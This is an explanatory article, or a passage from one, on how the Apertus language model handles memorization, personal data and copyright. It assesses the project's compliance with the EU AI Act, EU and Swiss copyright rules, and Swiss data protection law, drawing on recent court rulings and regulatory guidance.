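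The same applies to facts. If many pages mention that a person has a certain illness, a model can learn it from any of them and state it in different words. To prevent that, the mask would have to hide the key word in nearly every differently worded version. Short details are also easier to reproduce than long passages. A phone number may take up only a few tokens, and with one token in 50 hidden, most phone numbers will have no hidden tokens. The personal data filter did not remove phone numbers or street addresses either.

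The Apertus team prepared tests for some of these risks. They planted invented personal details, random strings of tokens, and copies of random strings with different lead-ins designed to defeat the hash. They also planted documents about 100 fictional events, some of them up to 1,000 times, to see what the model learns beyond exact wording. The memorization results in the 2025 report cover only the Gutenberg passages. The planted data and the weights are public, so outsiders could run the remaining tests. Independent tests would be worthwhile because all the Apertus results described here come from its developers.

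The developers kept the Goldfish loss for Apertus 1.5, which they built by training the first version further. If a page appears in both rounds of training, the same tokens stay hidden only if the developers kept the same tokenizer, window length and table of random numbers. With a new table, the second round would have trained the model on nearly all the tokens that the first had hidden.

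## Do these measures satisfy the EU AI Act and Swiss data protection law?

No authority appears to have ruled on whether Apertus complies with either law. The EU AI Act mainly requires the developers of an open-source model like Apertus to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. They have a good case that they meet both requirements, although their list of opt-outs is almost two years old. Compliance with Swiss data protection law is harder to judge, because the personal data filter leaves most kinds of personal data in the training text.

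### What the project claims

The project's claims about the law differ in strength. EPFL's launch promise of "due consideration" is the weakest, since a developer can consider a law carefully and still break it. Hernández-Cano and colleagues say their filters are "designed to yield" compliant models, which states only an intent. On its model card, the Swiss AI Initiative goes further and promises "fully compliant" training data, but it names no law in that sentence. A finding by a regulator or court would carry more weight than any of these claims.

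Hernández-Cano and colleagues list David Rosenthal and Livio Veraldi, lawyers at the Swiss firm Vischer, as advisers, and both are co-authors of the ACL paper. The two also published their own analysis of the law in 2025, but because of their role in the project, it is not an independent assessment of Apertus.

The project has since softened much of its wording. Between June and November 2026 the Swiss AI Initiative removed the promise to meet AI Act requirements from its home page, and the team replaced "data compliance" with "data responsibility" in the abstract of the ACL paper. The team also made a less obvious change to the main text. In 2025 it wrote that the filters were designed to produce models that comply, but in the ACL version it wrote only that the filters themselves "are designed to comply".

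The team does not seem to have given a reason, and the dates don't point to a single decision. Project co-lead Imanol Schlag used the heading "Responsible Data Practices" in slides from May 2026 (Schlag (2026)), but the home page still promised compliance a month later. The ACL paper also kept "Open and Compliant LLMs" in its title.

### Which EU duties apply

The AI Act covers every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including providers in third countries such as Switzerland, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Offering a model for download counts as placing it on the market. Under the rough test in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations. Even the 8B Apertus meets both criteria, since its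 training took about $7 \times 10^{23}$ operations at the usual estimate of six per parameter per token.

The duties began on 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply, but Apertus came out a month later, so the extension does not apply to it.

The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four duties, and the FAQ adds a fifth for providers outside the EU. The open-source exemption removes three of these five duties.

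| Duty | Does it apply to Apertus? | What the project published |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Not while the exemption holds | Technical report, code and checkpoints |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Not while the exemption holds | Model cards and technical report |
| Representative in the EU | Not while the exemption holds | None named in the 1.5 summary |
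| Policy to comply with EU copyright law | Yes | Opt-out filter and a document on the EU code of practice |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | One summary for each version |

To qualify, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. The provider must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and usage. The Apache 2.0 licence fits this description well, but Apertus 1.5 has two small complications. AIAL found that users must give contact details to download the 70B model, and the project has an acceptable use policy. Asking for contact details is probably harmless, but a binding restriction on use would be hard to reconcile with a rule that requires free use.

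Losing the exemption would create less work for Apertus than for most models, because the team has already published most of what the technical documentation would contain. The team would mainly need to put this material into the required form and appoint an EU representative.

### The systemic-risk threshold

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, whose providers must also assess and reduce dangers such as large-scale misuse. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's cumulative training compute exceeds $10^{25}$ floating-point operations. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report $6.74 \times 10^{24}$ for the 70B model, about two thirds of the threshold.

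Because the threshold applies to cumulative compute, the total for Apertus 1.5 includes the training of the first version, which its developers trained further. Another 2 trillion tokens at the same compute per token would bring the total to about $7.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOPs, still below the threshold. A 70B model would cross it at around 22 trillion tokens. The team plans version 2.0 for 2027, and a moderately larger model or dataset could end the exemption.

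The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Designation seems very unlikely for Apertus because it is well behind open-weight models of similar size in several areas.

### Enforcement in December 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), it can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. It can also fine a provider just for refusing a request for information.

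An amendment to the Act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union, entered into force on 27 July. It mainly gives organisations more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk AI systems. The law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that the amendment doesn't suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models, and the European Commission marks no change in its updated text of Article 53.

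The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office now expects providers to have their documents ready and to have either signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice or complied in another way.

That code is a set of voluntary commitments that providers can use to demonstrate compliance. In its summary for Apertus 1.5, the Swiss National AI Institute ticked "No" when asked whether it had signed. The summary also links to a file named "Apertus_EU_Code_of_Practice" and calls it "our Code of Practice", which a reader could easily take to mean that the institute had signed. The Apertus team has to show the Commission that its own measures are adequate, as does any provider that does not follow an approved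 code.

### How good is the public summary?

The European Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. Its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the template as a "common minimal baseline". *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that the purpose is to help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data.

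By that measure, Apertus does much better than most. The AI Accountability Lab gave the first summary an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, at the time the highest scores of any it had assessed, but wanted a more precise description of the content and a statement of which EU languages the data covered. It gave the Apertus 1.5 summary a C for transparency in August and has since raised that to a B+. In the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an overview of 80 summaries, recent OpenAI and Anthropic models mostly get a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The lab could not find a summary for another 46 models that it believes need one.

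These are grades from a university lab for how well a provider filled in a form. They have no legal force, and a clear, complete form can still contain doubtful statements. The Swiss National AI Institute makes at least three in the 1.5 summary:

- It writes that the project respects opt-outs "by all websites". Common Crawl does obey blocks on its own crawler everywhere, but the Apertus filter checked only the largest sites.
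- It describes a strict policy against share-alike licences, then lists a speech dataset, People's Speech, with the licence "CC-BY-SA / CC-BY". The "SA" stands for share-alike. The team may have used only the other part, as it did with some datasets, but the entry doesn't mention this.
- It claims that the Goldfish loss "disables verbatim memorization" of sequences longer than 50 tokens. The team's own tests found that the first version could recite much longer passages from a few famous works.

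The mandatory summary is also limited by its template, which lets a provider list a public dataset by name. A newspaper therefore can't tell from the FineWeb-2 entry whether the dataset includes its articles. The project's published data and filters are more useful for checking this.

### Is robots.txt the right test?

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the rightsholder has reserved that right. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers to have a policy to find and respect such reservations, "including through state-of-the-art technologies".

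Making a web page public therefore doesn't mean that its owner agreed to AI training. If the owner hasn't reserved their rights, the permission to copy comes from the law, through the EU's text and data mining exception. Some rightsholders object that lawmakers in 2019 weren't thinking of models that can generate competing articles and songs. But the AI Act expressly ties general-purpose models to this exception, which would be odd if it could never cover their training.

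Robots.txt is one recognised way to reserve rights, and signatories of the EU code commit to following it. The directive gives "machine-readable means" as one example of an appropriate reservation for online content, and owners can also use page metadata or other technical signals. Courts are still deciding what counts as a valid reservation. In December 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg ruled against a photographer who had relied on a website's terms of use, written in ordinary English, to keep a picture out of an AI dataset. The court held that such terms were not machine-readable by the technical standards of 2021, when the copying took place. The answer could be different for copies made today, since language models can read terms of use quite well and their developers would find that hard to dispute.

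A more basic problem is that the rightsholder, who has the right to object, may not control the website's robots.txt file. A freelance journalist, for example, can't edit the file of every site that carries her work. If a magazine allows AI crawlers, or another site copies her article, the Apertus filter cannot account for her objection. Any filter based on web addresses would probably have the same problem.

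In other respects the Apertus team did more than the law clearly requires. It treated a block on GPTBot as an opt-out from all AI training. An Amsterdam court took a narrower view in October 2024, when Dutch publishers sued a news-monitoring service. The publishers had blocked a few named AI bots, but the court did not accept this as a reservation of rights against the service, which used a different bot. The law is also unsettled on whether an opt-out affects copies lawfully made earlier.

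The out-of-date list is the weakest part of the policy. Its robots.txt files date from January 2025, which was fairly recent when the first version was trained. But preparing data for Apertus 1.5 meant making new copies, probably in 2025 and 2026, and a site that blocked AI crawlers after January 2025 could argue that its reservation was in force before those copies were made. Collecting the robots.txt files again would largely answer this objection, and the team has already collected them for nearly two million sites.

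### Does a memorized text count as a copy?

The text and data mining exception allows copying for analysis, but it's less clear whether it allows a model to keep the text. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled on this in a case that GEMA, the German music rights society, brought against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, which ChatGPT could reproduce in response to simple prompts. The court held that the model's parameters contained the lyrics, that this was a reproduction in the legal sense, and that the exception did not cover it.

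A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a different result in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, holding that an image model was not an "infringing copy" because it did not store the pictures it had learned from. The two rulings can be reconciled, because the Munich court found that the model had memorized specific works, whereas the London court was considering a model that, on the evidence, contained no copies. Both were first-instance decisions, and UK law is no longer tied to EU law, so they don't settle the matter.

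If the Munich view prevails, a developer could honour every opt-out, have the right to train on a text, and still infringe copyright by releasing weights that contain it. The Goldfish loss would then be more valuable legally than the AI Act alone suggests, since Article 53 doesn't mention memorization. The famous works that Apertus recited in its developers' tests are out of copyright, but song lyrics also circulate in many slightly different copies, so Apertus might recite them too. The published tests don't include lyrics, but anyone could check by prompting Apertus with the nine songs from the Munich case.

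### Swiss copyright law is a separate question

The project's universities and supercomputer are in Switzerland, so Swiss copyright law governs much of the copying. Since 2020, Article 24d of the Swiss Copyright Act has allowed people to copy works for scientific research if a technical process requires the copying and they have lawful access to the works. Unlike the EU's general exception for text and data mining, Article 24d gives copyright owners no opt-out.

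Two federal universities building an openly documented model have a good argument that they are doing research. The argument is weaker for the model's release and later use, because the licence lets any company use the model commercially, and Article 24d permits copying but does not clearly permit releasing a model that can reproduce the copied work.

A favourable ruling under Swiss law would not settle the EU duty. According to the AI Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, a provider that sells or gives away a model in the EU should follow the copyright rule wherever the training took place. Critics consider this an overreach because copyright law normally applies only within the territory that enacted it. The Apertus team avoided much of the dispute by honouring opt-outs, even though Swiss law may not have required it.

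### Personal data under Swiss law

Unlike copyright, which protects works, data protection law protects the people whom information is about. Switzerland's Federal Act on Data Protection defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In November 2023 the Federal Data Protection and Information Commissioner, who supervises compliance, stated that the Act applies directly to AI. The commissioner wrote that developers must make the purpose, functioning and data sources of AI processing transparent, and Apertus does well on this point.

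It does less well on the data itself. The filter replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers. Under the Act, a name with a street address is also clearly personal data, and so is a post about someone's illness if readers can work out who it concerns. Health information is also classed as sensitive data, which has stronger protection. By this definition, the training text must contain personal data about a vast number of people. The phrase "Removes PII" on the June home page is true of only a few kinds of PII.

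This doesn't make the training unlawful, because Swiss law has no general ban on processing personal data without consent. A company may usually process information that people made public themselves, unless they have expressly objected. But much of the information about a person on the web was written by someone else. In a 2023 joint statement on web scraping, the commissioner and data protection authorities from other countries also pointed out that publicly accessible personal information is still subject to data protection law in most places.

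EPFL and ETH Zurich are also federal institutions, and federal bodies generally need a basis in statute to process personal data. The Swiss data protection act relaxes the rules for research that isn't about particular individuals. Among other conditions, the researchers must anonymise the data as soon as the purpose allows and publish results only in a form that doesn't identify anyone. Developing a language model fits this description well, since the developers want it to learn language and aren't interested in particular people. But if the released weights count as a published result, and the model can state a named person's date of birth, the last condition becomes a problem. There seems to be no Swiss decision on this.

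Evidence about what the model reveals would strengthen the case for Apertus. A regulator would learn more from results for the invented personal details that the team planted than from the number of email addresses the filter replaced.

### What happens when someone asks for deletion?

A person who finds personal information in the training data can ask the dataset's owner or the Apertus team to remove it. The model card gives an email address for these requests and for requests about copyrighted content. Removing a page from the dataset helps only with future versions, and retraining a 70B model for each request would be extremely expensive.

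The team proposes an output filter, a separate program that would remove personal data from the model's responses based on the deletion requests the team has received. The card for the first 70B model advises users to download and apply the filter every six months, but also states, "Currently no output filter is provided." There may not yet have been a request that required one.

Even a good filter would be optional to install, and someone looking for private information would be the least likely to install it. A filter containing a plain list of names would also reveal who had asked for privacy, so the developers would need to disguise the entries. Open weights make it easier to check what Apertus learned about a person, but much harder to withdraw that information.
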